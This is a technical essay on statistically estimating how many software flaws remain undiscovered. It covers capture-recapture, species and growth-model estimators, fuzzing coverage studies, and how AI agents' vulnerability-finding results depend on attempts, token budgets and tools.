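Suppose a model finds 30 flaws in a program, a human team working separately finds 24, and 12 of the flaws are on both lists. The team found 12 of the model's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the program, its 24 findings are 40% of the total, which must be 60. Writing n₁ and n₂ for the numbers found by each search and m for the number found by both, this is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

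$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

The two searches found 42 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that 18 remain unseen.

The formula gives no answer when m is zero, and it is biased when the counts are small. Chapman's correction, from 1951, fixes the first problem and reduces the second:

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

Here it gives 59. A 95% confidence interval designed for small counts runs from about 48 to 93.

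False reports inflate this estimate too. With six false reports on each list and none in common, the counts would be 36, 30 and 12, and the estimate would be 90. Missed matches also inflate it. If there were no false reports but the evaluator didn't notice that three pairs of reports described the same flaws, m would be 9 and the estimate 80.

### When both searches find the same easy flaws

The formula allows one search to be stronger than the other. But it assumes that each search is no more likely to find a flaw the other found than one the other missed, and this is usually false.

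Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, which a search finds with probability 0.9, and 100 hard ones, which it finds with probability 0.1. On average, the search finds 18 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. A second search of the same kind also finds 28, and about 17 are on both lists. The estimated total is 28 × 28 / 17.2, or about 46, but the true total is 120. The two searches have found about 39 different flaws, so the evaluator would conclude that about seven remain instead of 81.

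The table keeps the first search the same and changes the second, which always finds 28 flaws on average.

| Second search's chance of finding each flaw | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy 90%, hard 10% | 17.2 | 46 |
| Every flaw 23% | 6.5 | 120 |
| Easy 5%, hard 27% | 3.6 | 218 |

The estimate in the middle row is correct even though the first search still finds easy flaws far more often than hard ones. To see why, let a and b be the chances that the first and second searches find a given flaw, and let N be the true number of flaws. The expected overlap is N times the average of ab, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of a and b. The estimate is therefore roughly

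$$\frac{n_1n_2}{m}\approx\frac{N}{1+\operatorname{cov}(a,b)/(\bar a\,\bar b)}$$

If the same flaws are easy for both searches, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If each search is good at finding what the other misses, the estimate is too high. If the program had 500 more flaws that neither search could find, all three counts would stay the same, and so would the estimate.

### More searches, groups and planted flaws

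Grouping the flaws by difficulty would correct the estimate in the example. The formula would give 18 × 18 / 16.2 = 20 easy flaws and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 hard ones. But the second figure depends on a single shared flaw. If each search finds exactly ten of the hard flaws, the two searches have none in common about a third of the time, and the formula fails because it divides by zero. If they have two in common, the estimate drops to 50 hard flaws.

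The evaluator also has to decide which flaws are hard to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which Wohlin and colleagues grouped the errors in a text by how many readers had found them. The estimate was still too low when they split the errors at 40% of the readers, and too high when they put the errors that only one reader had found in a separate group.

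More searches also help by showing how many flaws turned up only once or twice. Six searches like those in the first row of the table would find about 67 flaws. Chao's lower bound, adjusted for a small number of searches, would put the total number of flaws at about 120, and the first-order jackknife would put it at 96. Chao's bound is this accurate here only because all the hard flaws are equally hard to find.

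With three or more searches, the evaluator can also compare the estimates from each pair. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Similar estimates are less informative, because any two of those six searches would give an estimate of about 46.

Statisticians have models in which the chance of finding a flaw depends on the flaw, the searcher or both. These models require an assumption about how difficulty varies, and Link's work on animal populations showed that the data may not be enough to test that assumption.

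Another approach is to plant artificial flaws and see what share of them a search finds, as Mills proposed for software in 1972. Later researchers objected that planted flaws are much easier to find than natural ones. Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* gives an example from a US government contest. In 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws planted in open-source software, along with 18 real ones. If they had also found 86% of the real flaws, there would have been only about 21 real flaws in total, which is implausibly few for large programs.

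Aggarwal and Singh also describe a version of capture-recapture that the security researcher Dan Geer applied to software. Maintainers fix everything the first search finds, and a second search of equal effort looks for what is left. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, the estimated original total is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). In their hypothetical case, an AI system finds 800 flaws and then 720, so the estimate is 8,000. This method avoids matching the two lists, but it has the same bias. In the example with 20 easy and 100 hard flaws, the second search would find 10.8 new flaws on average, and the estimate would again be 46. The estimate is also very sensitive to chance. If the second search found 760 flaws instead of 720, a difference of about one standard deviation, the estimate would double to 16,000.

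### The record in software inspections

Software teams have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Several people inspect the document separately, and the team uses the overlap between their lists of defects to estimate how many they all missed. Eick and colleagues were the first to try this, on design documents. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors, who found the estimates plausible. This is weak evidence, because people who have missed the same defects are likely to find the same low estimate plausible.

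Briand and colleagues had a better test, which used inspections by software professionals at NASA of requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people inspected each document, and the researchers combined them into every possible team of a given size. The table shows the median error of three of the estimators for small teams.

| What the estimator allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
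|---|---:|---:|
| No differences between defects or inspectors | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, allowing for differences in difficulty clearly improved the estimates, and they recommend the jackknife. Chao's estimators had smaller typical errors but sometimes produced enormous overestimates. Allowing for differences in skill as well added little, perhaps because all the inspectors were experienced.

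Because most of the estimates were too low, Briand and colleagues tried multiplying each one by a constant based on the other documents. With two inspectors, the jackknife estimate had a median error of −52%, so they had to roughly double it. This brought the median error close to zero but nearly quadrupled the variance. Estimates that had been about right became too high, and the worst underestimates stayed well below the truth. An evaluator therefore can't fix overlap estimates with a standard multiplier, even knowing that they usually run low.

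Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues report in *Estimating the number of components with defects post-release* that capture-recapture and related methods worked "quite well" in a case study. But the study estimated how many components had any defects, which is easier than estimating the total number of defects.

### How often outsiders rediscover a flaw

Security researchers have also studied overlap, because a government that secretly keeps a software flaw for its own use risks someone else finding it. Two studies in 2017 gave very different estimates of that risk.

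*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private stockpile of more than 200 working exploits collected over 14 years. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the 14 years taken as one period.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same software flaw to the developer. It included only the more serious flaws.

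| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct those in the original version, which put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, according to the news site Naked Security. Herr and his co-authors then found that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing system, or a single person, reporting the same flaw twice.

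The gap between the two studies is largest over short periods. Within three months, Herr and colleagues' rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, both more than ten times Ablon and Bogart's figure. The rates differ partly because the studies compared different groups. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws with one another. Ablon and Bogart compared a private group with the public, and they suggest that the two look for different flaws and use different techniques.

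Herr and colleagues' count also has errors in both directions. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded. Records can be incomplete even before a patch. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records. But researchers also follow each other's published work and look in the same places, so some of the recorded rediscoveries weren't independent.

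In the Lincoln-Petersen formula, the rediscovery rate is m/n₁, and dividing n₂ by it gives the total. A rate of 12.7% implies a total about eight times what the second search found, and a rate of 5.76% about 17 times, so the choice of which searchers to compare can double the estimate. The rate can also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its participants rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. An overlap measured on all flaws could therefore make the most dangerous ones look easier to rediscover than they are.

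### Overlap between AI models

The evidence on AI models is thinner, and much of it lacks the counts that the formula needs. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that compared 45 agents sharing a forum with agents working independently to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The two approaches found surprisingly few of the same flaws, according to PentesterLab (2026), a security training company.

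This doesn't show that the projects contain a vast number of flaws. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that each independent agent had its own section of code to search. That wouldn't bias the estimate if the swarm had searched all the code evenly, but the swarm chose where to look. A fairer comparison uses only the swarm's findings in the sections that the independent agents also searched. Anthropic plotted those findings separately. The swarm also counts as one search rather than 45, because its agents shared what they learned.

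Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether five other models could find two of the flaws that Anthropic had announced for Claude Mythos Preview. None did without very revealing hints. Anthropic had probably chosen to announce some of its most impressive findings, so this result is weak evidence of how much the models' easier findings overlap. A model that recognises a flaw in a short piece of code may not find it in a whole program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this point about an earlier study by the security company AISLE, which people had cited as showing that cheap models could match Mythos. Since hints can also lead a model to a flaw it would otherwise miss, m should include only flaws that both models found unaided.

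PentesterLab also describes a test by the company Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. In most cases, combining a model's three runs substantially raised the number of flaws it found. Other people had already found these flaws, so their work counts as the first search, and the share of the flaws a model found is m/n₁ in the formula. This share is too high if the model read about any of the flaws in training.

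In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE's Vlcek argues that everyone who gives the same public model a generic prompt will find the same flaws, and that different analysis tools run on the same code produce findings that "barely overlap". He gives no figures, and his company sells such a tool. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advises security teams to switch between models because one model tends to examine code the same way each time. Both claims are plausible, but an evaluator would need to measure the overlap on their own target.

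### Choosing the searches

Two searches that use the same model with different prompts are a poor pair to compare, because they will probably miss most of the same vulnerabilities. Two models from different developers may be better, though they have learned from much of the same public code and security writing. A model and a human team are likely to differ more, and so are a model that reads code and a fuzzer. Both searches should cover the entire program, in the same version, and neither should have access to the other's findings.

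The comparison is useful even without the formula. In the first example, the human team found 12 flaws that the model had missed. An attacker could use both methods and find at least the 42 flaws that the two searches found together.

The evaluator can also use the record of the model's attempts to check whether the same flaws are easy to find in both searches. Suppose 14 of the 30 flaws the model found turned up in many attempts, and the team found 10 of those. The other 16 turned up in only one or two attempts, and the team found 2 of them. The team's success rate is 71% on the flaws that were easy for the model and 12.5% on the hard ones, so the 40% average is far too high for flaws the model missed.

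Grouping the flaws this way roughly doubles the original estimate of 60. The team's 12 other findings belong with the hard flaws, since the model never found them. The model then has 16 hard flaws and the team has 14, with two found by both, which gives an estimate of 112 hard flaws. Adding the 14 easy ones makes 126. With Chapman's correction, the total is 98. Both totals depend on just two shared flaws, but they are probably still too low, because the flaws the model never found are likely to be harder than those it found once or twice.

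## Bug-growth models and how forecasts have fared in software testing

Species estimators and overlap estimates need flaws to be found more than once. Software teams usually fix a flaw soon after they find it, so their records often have only one date per flaw. Growth models are curves fitted to those dates, so they don't need repeat finds. Engineers call them software reliability growth models because a program becomes more reliable as programmers remove its flaws. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, describes how the computer maker Tandem used them to predict how many defects remained in a program and so judge whether it was ready to ship.

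### Two curves through one record

Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the best-known growth models in 1979. As *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) explains, it assumes that every flaw has the same constant chance of causing a failure and that programmers fix each one instantly and perfectly. If a program starts with a flaws and each has a chance b of showing up per attempt, new flaws appear at a rate of b times the number left. The expected number found after t attempts is then

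$$\mu(t)=a\left(1-e^{-bt}\right)$$

This is almost the same as the discovery curve when every flaw has the same success probability, because (1 − b)ᵗ is close to e⁻ᵇᵗ for small b. The asymptote is a.

The Musa-Okumoto model has no asymptote:

$$\mu(t)=\alpha\ln(1+\beta t)$$

Once t is large, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3α flaws. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) groups this curve with models that assume programmers introduce new flaws while fixing old ones. But the curve also describes a program that nobody changes, if the program has equal numbers of flaws with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being found per attempt, about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and so on for each further tenfold drop.

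Suppose a model searching a program has found 13 distinct flaws after 100 attempts, 22 after 200, 29 after 300, 35 after 400 and 39 after 500. The table shows both curves, fitted to these five numbers by least squares. For the first, a is 51.9 and b is 0.00278. For the second, α is 29.6 and β is 0.00555.

| Attempts | Flaws found | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 13 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
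| 200 | 22 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| 300 | 29 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| 400 | 35 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| 500 | 39 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 1,000 | | 49 | 56 |
| 5,000 | | 52 | 99 |
| 50,000 | | 52 | 167 |

Both curves match the record to within half a flaw, but at 50,000 attempts one forecast is more than three times the other. Doubling the number of attempts might not show which is right, because the curves predict 10 and 17 more flaws in the next 500 attempts, and counts of that size typically vary by three or four through chance alone.

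*Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* recommends trying several models and choosing the one that fits the data best. That wouldn't help here, because the two models fit about equally well. Ullah, Morisio and Vetro’ more usefully measured fit and prediction separately when they compared eight growth models, including Musa-Okumoto and Goel-Okumoto, on fifty sets of failure data.

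The total number of flaws may not stay fixed either. *Software reliability growth models* (Wood, 1997) compared the models' assumptions with Tandem's practice and pointed out that programmers added new code during testing, which could raise the total. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the same version of the program for every attempt.

### Testing as species discovery

Fuzzers try millions of random inputs, so they provide much longer records than ordinary testing. Böhme treats testing as species discovery, in which each input is like an animal caught in a survey. Its species can be any behaviour the tester wants to count, such as a crash, a path through the program or a line of code, and one input can belong to several. A tester can therefore use ecologists' formulas to estimate how much a longer run would find.

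Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, quotes an old objection to this idea from the computer scientist John Rushby, who argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour is continuous. Software isn't continuous, so a program can work on one input and fail on a nearly identical one. It is also easy to write a program with a branch that random inputs would almost never reach. Böhme replies that the statistics don't need continuity, which answers Rushby's argument, and that typical programs don't resemble such counterexamples. The claim about typical programs is less reassuring to a security evaluator, since an attacker may need only one very rare flaw.

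Böhme tested the idea on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, by forecasting what share of its code a fuzzer would reach. Eight of 11 forecasts were within one percentage point of the true figure. But for at least five of those eight, a forecast of no change would also have been within a point, because coverage was barely rising. The largest miss was a forecast made after ten minutes, when the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code. It predicted 71.7% five minutes later, but coverage jumped to 83.3%. Coverage rose from 87.6% after two hours to 96.6% after ten hours, but none of the 11 forecasts spanned that period.

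### Why new findings cost exponentially more

Under Böhme and Falk's law, exponentially more machines find at most linearly more new flaws. If each doubling of the number of machines uncovers one more flaw, finding ten more takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many machines. This logarithmic growth matches the Musa-Okumoto curve at large t, with the number of machines in place of time.

They explain the law by the spacing of the flaws' probabilities, as in the example with four flaws. If the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget makes roughly the same number of additional flaws likely to be found. In their simulations, the curve for 1,000 such flaws was almost straight. The law fails if only one flaw exists or if all flaws are equally likely.

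The simulated flaws ranged in rarity over 32 doublings of the budget, but the published curves stop after 20, before the flaws run out. The simulations therefore show that an even spread of rarities would produce the law, but they can't show how far that spread continues in a real program.

In the real data, a straight line explained more than 98% of the variation in the number of crashes and in the amount of code reached for the 263 programs in the largest set. But those results covered only three doublings, from one machine to eight. The Goel-Okumoto curve fitted above would pass the same test even though it levels off at 52 flaws. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explains 99.7% of the variation in its values at 100, 200, 400 and 800 attempts. The test on known vulnerabilities is somewhat stronger because it covers up to eight doublings, though it includes only 25 programs.

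### Maxima that turned out to be false

Longer runs give better evidence on whether the curves level off. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 widely used programs, which took more than a century of processor time in total. They plotted coverage against time on a logarithmic scale and saw no plateau for 31 of the 32 programs. For most programs, the plot was close to a straight line, at least after the first hour.

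The same curves do seem to flatten on a linear time axis. Suppose a fuzzer reaches 1,000 more branches with each tenfold increase in time. It gains 1,000 between the first hour and the tenth, but only 67 during the seventh day. A tester on the seventh day could easily conclude that the search was almost finished, even though the next tenfold increase in time would bring another 1,000.

Liyanage and colleagues then tested seven species estimators, including versions of Chao's formula and the jackknife. They started with five small programs, each with at most 228 basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch). A fuzzer reached everything it could in these programs within a million inputs, so the true totals were known. The estimates were too low at first and then too high, but became accurate as the runs continued. The jackknife did best overall.

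The maximum was much harder to estimate for larger programs. For six real programs, the table shows how many blocks the fuzzer had reached after one day, the range of the seven estimates of the maximum at that point, and how many blocks it had reached after a week. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Program | Reached after a day | Estimated maximum | Reached after a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
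| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, the fuzzer exceeded all seven estimates within the week. On readelf, it exceeded three and fell just short of the other four. The worst miss was on ffmpeg, a video program, where the first-order jackknife predicted 66 more blocks and the fuzzer found 7,259.

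Chao's formula gives only a lower bound, so these results don't contradict it. Early estimates could also be far above anything the fuzzer reached, and perhaps far too high. After 15 minutes on jasper, Chao's formula gave a maximum of 11,213 blocks, but a week's fuzzing reached only 4,584.

Analysing the code without running it should in principle give an upper limit, but in practice this failed too. One advanced tool counted 8,850 reachable blocks in ffmpeg, less than half the number the fuzzer reached.

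In a further experiment that helps explain the errors, Liyanage and colleagues simulated independent inputs that hit each block at the same rate as the fuzzer had during the week. This meant that the true total was known and the search couldn't learn from earlier inputs. The estimates were still poor until the simulated search had made about a tenth of the effort needed to reach everything. After that, they were within 3% of the true total. For example, if a search needs 30 days to find everything, the jackknife gets within 3% after about three days.

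The fuzzer's ability to learn therefore can't be the only cause of false maxima. Many blocks were too rare to show up in the early record. The experiment was also easier than the real problem, because its total included only blocks the fuzzer had found within the week. The estimates become reliable in the last tenfold stretch of a search, but an evaluator has no independent way to know when that stretch has begun.

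### When the search learns from its own findings

Most modern fuzzers use adaptive search. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and makes small changes to it to try to reach more. This breaks the assumption that each flaw's probability of being found stays the same, and statisticians call the resulting error adaptive bias.

Suppose an input must pass two checks to reach a flaw, and a random input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each. A fuzzer that starts from scratch each time needs about a million inputs to find the flaw. A fuzzer that saves the first input that passes the first check, then concentrates on variations that still pass it, needs about 2,000. An attacker who saves progress between the milestones of a long attack needs fewer attempts for the same reason.

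The bias can go in either direction. Before any input passes the first check, the record contains nothing about the code behind that check, so forecasts are too low. Böhme attributes the 12-point jump that his forecast missed to this kind of adaptation. Just after an input passes, many newly reached pieces of code appear as singletons. They look rare, but the fuzzer will soon reach them repeatedly, so a forecast made then can be too high. Chao's overestimate of the number of paths in the same program probably arose this way.

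One response to adaptive bias is to wait for it to shrink. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) measured the bias as the difference in discovery rate between a fuzzer that learns and one that doesn't. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, reports that the 2021 study found this difference shrinks as a run goes on.

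Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed a correction that can be used earlier. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a short stretch of the run, during which the probabilities haven't changed much.
2. Shuffle the order of the results within it, so that they behave like independent samples from the average probabilities for that stretch.
3. Estimate the discovery rate from the singletons and doubletons, and repeat for many overlapping stretches.
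4. Plot the rate against time on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line to the later part and extend it.

They tested this on 30 week-long runs of each of five programs. Each forecast started between 25 and 125 hours into a run and covered a further period 0.5 to 3 times as long as the run so far. They report that, on four of the programs, their errors were at least ten times smaller than those of a standard ecological formula. On the fifth, the two methods often performed about equally.

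The corrected forecasts still tended to make a search look closer to finished than it was. In one test, both methods predicted when the discovery rate on freetype2 would fall to a chosen threshold. At the predicted time, the actual rate was typically 72% above the threshold for the new method and 149% above it for the older formula.

The method forecasts the rate of finding new bugs, and the total found depends on how steeply that rate falls. If the rate is proportional to t⁻ˢ, the total levels off when s is greater than 1, grows logarithmically when s equals 1, and grows faster than that when s is less than 1. A small error in s can therefore change whether the forecast total levels off.

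### The Sydney group's tests

Researchers at the University of Sydney have since been testing whether maximum coverage can be estimated reliably. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned checks. In the first, the researchers would generate large artificial programs, for which they know exactly what is reachable, and see whether 12 estimators find the right total. In the second, they would group the same fuzzing results from real programs into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and an hour. The choice of interval is arbitrary, so a reliable estimate shouldn't depend much on it.

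In February 2026, Attanayake and colleagues presented a plan to test a proposed stopping rule. The idea is that adaptive bias becomes negligible once there are as many doubletons as singletons, and that from then on there are no more unseen pieces of code than singletons. The second claim has been proved only for code whose pieces are all equally likely to be reached. The group accepts that exceptions exist and wants to know whether they are common in practice.

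Exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that have each turned up slightly more than twice on average, and 200 others that are each 200 times rarer. The search would have found about 27 flaws exactly once and 27 exactly twice, but about 209 would still be unseen. An evaluator who stopped there would assume that at most 27 remained.

Another possible remedy is to assume a shape for the distribution of probabilities. The group tested this in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), using six distributions on seven benchmark programs. The Zipf-Mandelbrot distribution clearly fitted the data best, but its estimates of the maximum were no more accurate than those from methods that assume no distribution.

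One would expect this if the common pieces of code dominate the measure of fit while the rare ones determine the maximum. Attanayake and colleagues also say that existing estimators often overestimate the maximum, whereas the 2023 study found mostly underestimates. The two findings may be compatible, since the error can depend on the formula and on when the estimate is made. After 15 minutes on jasper, the three Chao-type estimates were far above what the fuzzer reached in a week, while the other four were below it. After a day, all seven were below it. Because the error can go in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for it by always adding or always subtracting a margin.

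### What carries over to AI agents

The same mathematics applies if each attempt by an AI agent starts fresh. An agent learns a lot within an attempt, for example by reading an error message and trying again, but the attempt as a whole still has a fixed probability of finding each flaw. Adaptive bias begins when information passes between attempts, through shared notes or a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

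In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk compared 32 fuzzers that shared useful inputs with 32 that did not. The isolated fuzzers did little better than fuzzers that didn't learn at all, while the sharing ones reached far more code. With sharing, coverage still grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines, but much more steeply. A forecast from isolated agents could likewise fall well short of what a cooperating team would find. To forecast for teams, an evaluator can treat a whole team's run as one attempt and repeat it from scratch several times, though this takes a lot of compute.

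The warning about plateaus also applies to agents. An agent's discovery curve can look flat on an ordinary scale while still rising steadily on a logarithmic one, so evaluators should plot both. The Sydney group's grouping check also works for agents. If combining attempts in batches of five changes the estimated total by much more than its margin of error, the attempts probably aren't independent.

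The numbers from fuzzing don't carry over to agents. Some file formats begin with a fixed code, often four bytes long. A random input has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of matching a four-byte code, but an agent that reads the program can just copy it. An agent may therefore often find flaws that a fuzzer almost never hits, and it may overlook some that a fuzzer finds in seconds. Nobody has shown that an agent's probabilities of finding different flaws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the exponential-cost law is only a hypothesis for agents.

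The amount of data also differs. Böhme's fuzzer tried about 64 million inputs in 12 hours, while Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used about a thousand runs. Most of the fuzzing results are based on counts of thousands of pieces of code, but an evaluator may have only a few dozen flaws to count, so chance affects the forecast much more.

Fuzzing records from working software also mix old bugs with newly introduced ones. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million short fuzzing sessions on 878 open-source projects. The fuzzers found many bugs early on because many predated the fuzzing, and coverage kept rising afterwards. Meanwhile, programmers were changing the code, and Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 77% of such bugs came from recent changes. A growth curve fitted to the first few months of such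 a record would mostly describe the backlog of old bugs, so it would be of little use for predicting the steady supply of new ones.

In both kinds of search, the forecast covers only flaws that the scorer can recognise. Böhme gives the example of an input that lets a user gain extra privileges without crashing the program. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss it every time, so a forecast extrapolated from its results would leave it out too.

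### How to run a backtest

Since a good fit says so little about the forecast, evaluators need to test forecasts directly. A backtest hides the later part of a record, forecasts it from the earlier part and compares the two. The procedure is simple:

1. Before looking at the results, write down the quantity to forecast, the methods to compare and the largest acceptable error.
2. Choose several places to cut the record, at the same ratio as the real forecast. To forecast 4,000 attempts from 400, include a test that forecasts 400 from the first 40.
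3. Fit each method using only the attempts before the cut. This includes choosing any settings, such as how many terms to keep in a smoothed forecast.
4. Compare the forecast with what happened, and note whether it was too high or too low.
5. Make the same comparison for a naive forecast, such as no further findings or a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A method that can't beat these isn't adding anything.
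6. Shuffle the attempts and repeat the test many times. The spread of errors shows how much chance matters.

For the fourth step, *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) uses the relative error, which is the forecast total minus the actual total, divided by the actual total. It plots this error against the share of the testing time used for the fit, to show how quickly a method improves with more data. Evaluators should also calculate the error for new findings alone, because counting those already recorded makes any forecast look better. For ffmpeg, the jackknife's estimate after a day was 32% below the week's total, but its forecast of new blocks alone was 99% too low.

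The shuffled tests also check for independence. If the attempts are independent and the setup stayed the same, their order doesn't matter, and the error in the original order should be typical of the errors in the shuffled orders. If it is much larger, later attempts probably built on earlier ones or the setup changed, and the evaluator shouldn't trust formulas that assume independent attempts and a fixed setup.

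A short record may not distinguish good methods from bad ones. In the example with 39 flaws, when both growth models are fitted to the first 300 attempts, Goel-Okumoto predicts 8 more flaws by the 500th attempt and Musa-Okumoto predicts 10. The actual number was 10, which slightly favours Musa-Okumoto, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of two.

It may also be impossible to backtest a forecast at the required ratio. To check a forecast of 50,000 attempts from 500, the evaluator would have to forecast all 500 from the first five, which in this example would probably contain no flaws. With a longer record from a cheaper model on the same program, the evaluator can at least test a method over a hundredfold range, although the stronger model's rare flaws may be spread differently.

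## When better elicitation moves the curve

Every forecast so far, whether from pass@k, species counts or growth models, applies to the setup that produced its data. An attacker can change the setup, and the old curve doesn't limit how well the new setup can perform.

### A new setup has a new curve

In the program with four flaws, one attempt finds the flaws with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Suppose the model now gets a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, and the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. One attempt can now also find three more flaws, each with probability 0.05, that the model could never have found without the debugger.

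| Attempts | Expected findings without the debugger | With the debugger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.76 | 4.01 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 6.85 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 7.00 |

The model finds as many flaws, on average, in ten attempts with the debugger as in unlimited attempts without it. The evaluator could not have predicted this from the earlier attempts, because without the debugger, no number of attempts would reveal a flaw the model had zero probability of finding.

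Such zeros usually come from the setup. For example, a task that takes at least 30 million tokens is impossible under a limit of 10 million.

Changing the setup can be cheap. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 against the leader's 80. Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with an attack program, and the result undercut the ranking.

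### More attempts or longer attempts

An attacker with B tokens can make B/L attempts of L tokens each. If one attempt of that length succeeds with probability p(L), the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\left(1-p(L)\right)^{B/L}$$

The table shows five ways to split 100 million tokens on two invented tasks. Task A is a long chain of steps. Task B depends on having the right idea early, so longer attempts rarely help.

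| Attempts and length | A, one attempt | A, all attempts | B, one attempt | B, all attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 of 5 million tokens | 0% | 0% | 5% | 64% |
| 10 of 10 million | 2% | 18% | 6% | 46% |
| 4 of 25 million | 15% | 48% | 7% | 25% |
| 2 of 50 million | 40% | 64% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 of 100 million | 55% | 55% | 8% | 8% |

An evaluator who limited each attempt to 5 million tokens would never see task A solved, however many attempts they made. An evaluator who made a single long attempt at task B would put the chance of success at 8%, when splitting the same tokens across shorter attempts could raise it to 64%.

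For a large budget, the best length is roughly the one that uses the fewest tokens per success, L/p(L). On task A this falls from 500 million tokens at the 10-million limit to 125 million at the 50-million limit, then rises to 182 million. AISI and Irregular found the same dip on their difficult tasks. The dip occurs because short limits cut off attempts that would have succeeded, while long limits spend more tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

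Average success rates don't show how best to split a token budget between attempts. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 short attempts at each would solve 72% of them, compared with 30% for one long attempt. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never the rest, the short attempts would still solve only 5%. The evaluator therefore needs to run repeated attempts at each task at more than one length.

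*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI researchers, measured the effect of splitting. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts per task. In five of those attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could resubmit within the same attempt. In the other five, it could resubmit but got no such feedback. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read, software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

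The table shows how much the average score rose when the researchers replaced the usual token limit with their own higher one. The last two columns compare one attempt at the higher limit with ten attempts that split the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | AISI's limit | Gain, in points | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
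| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
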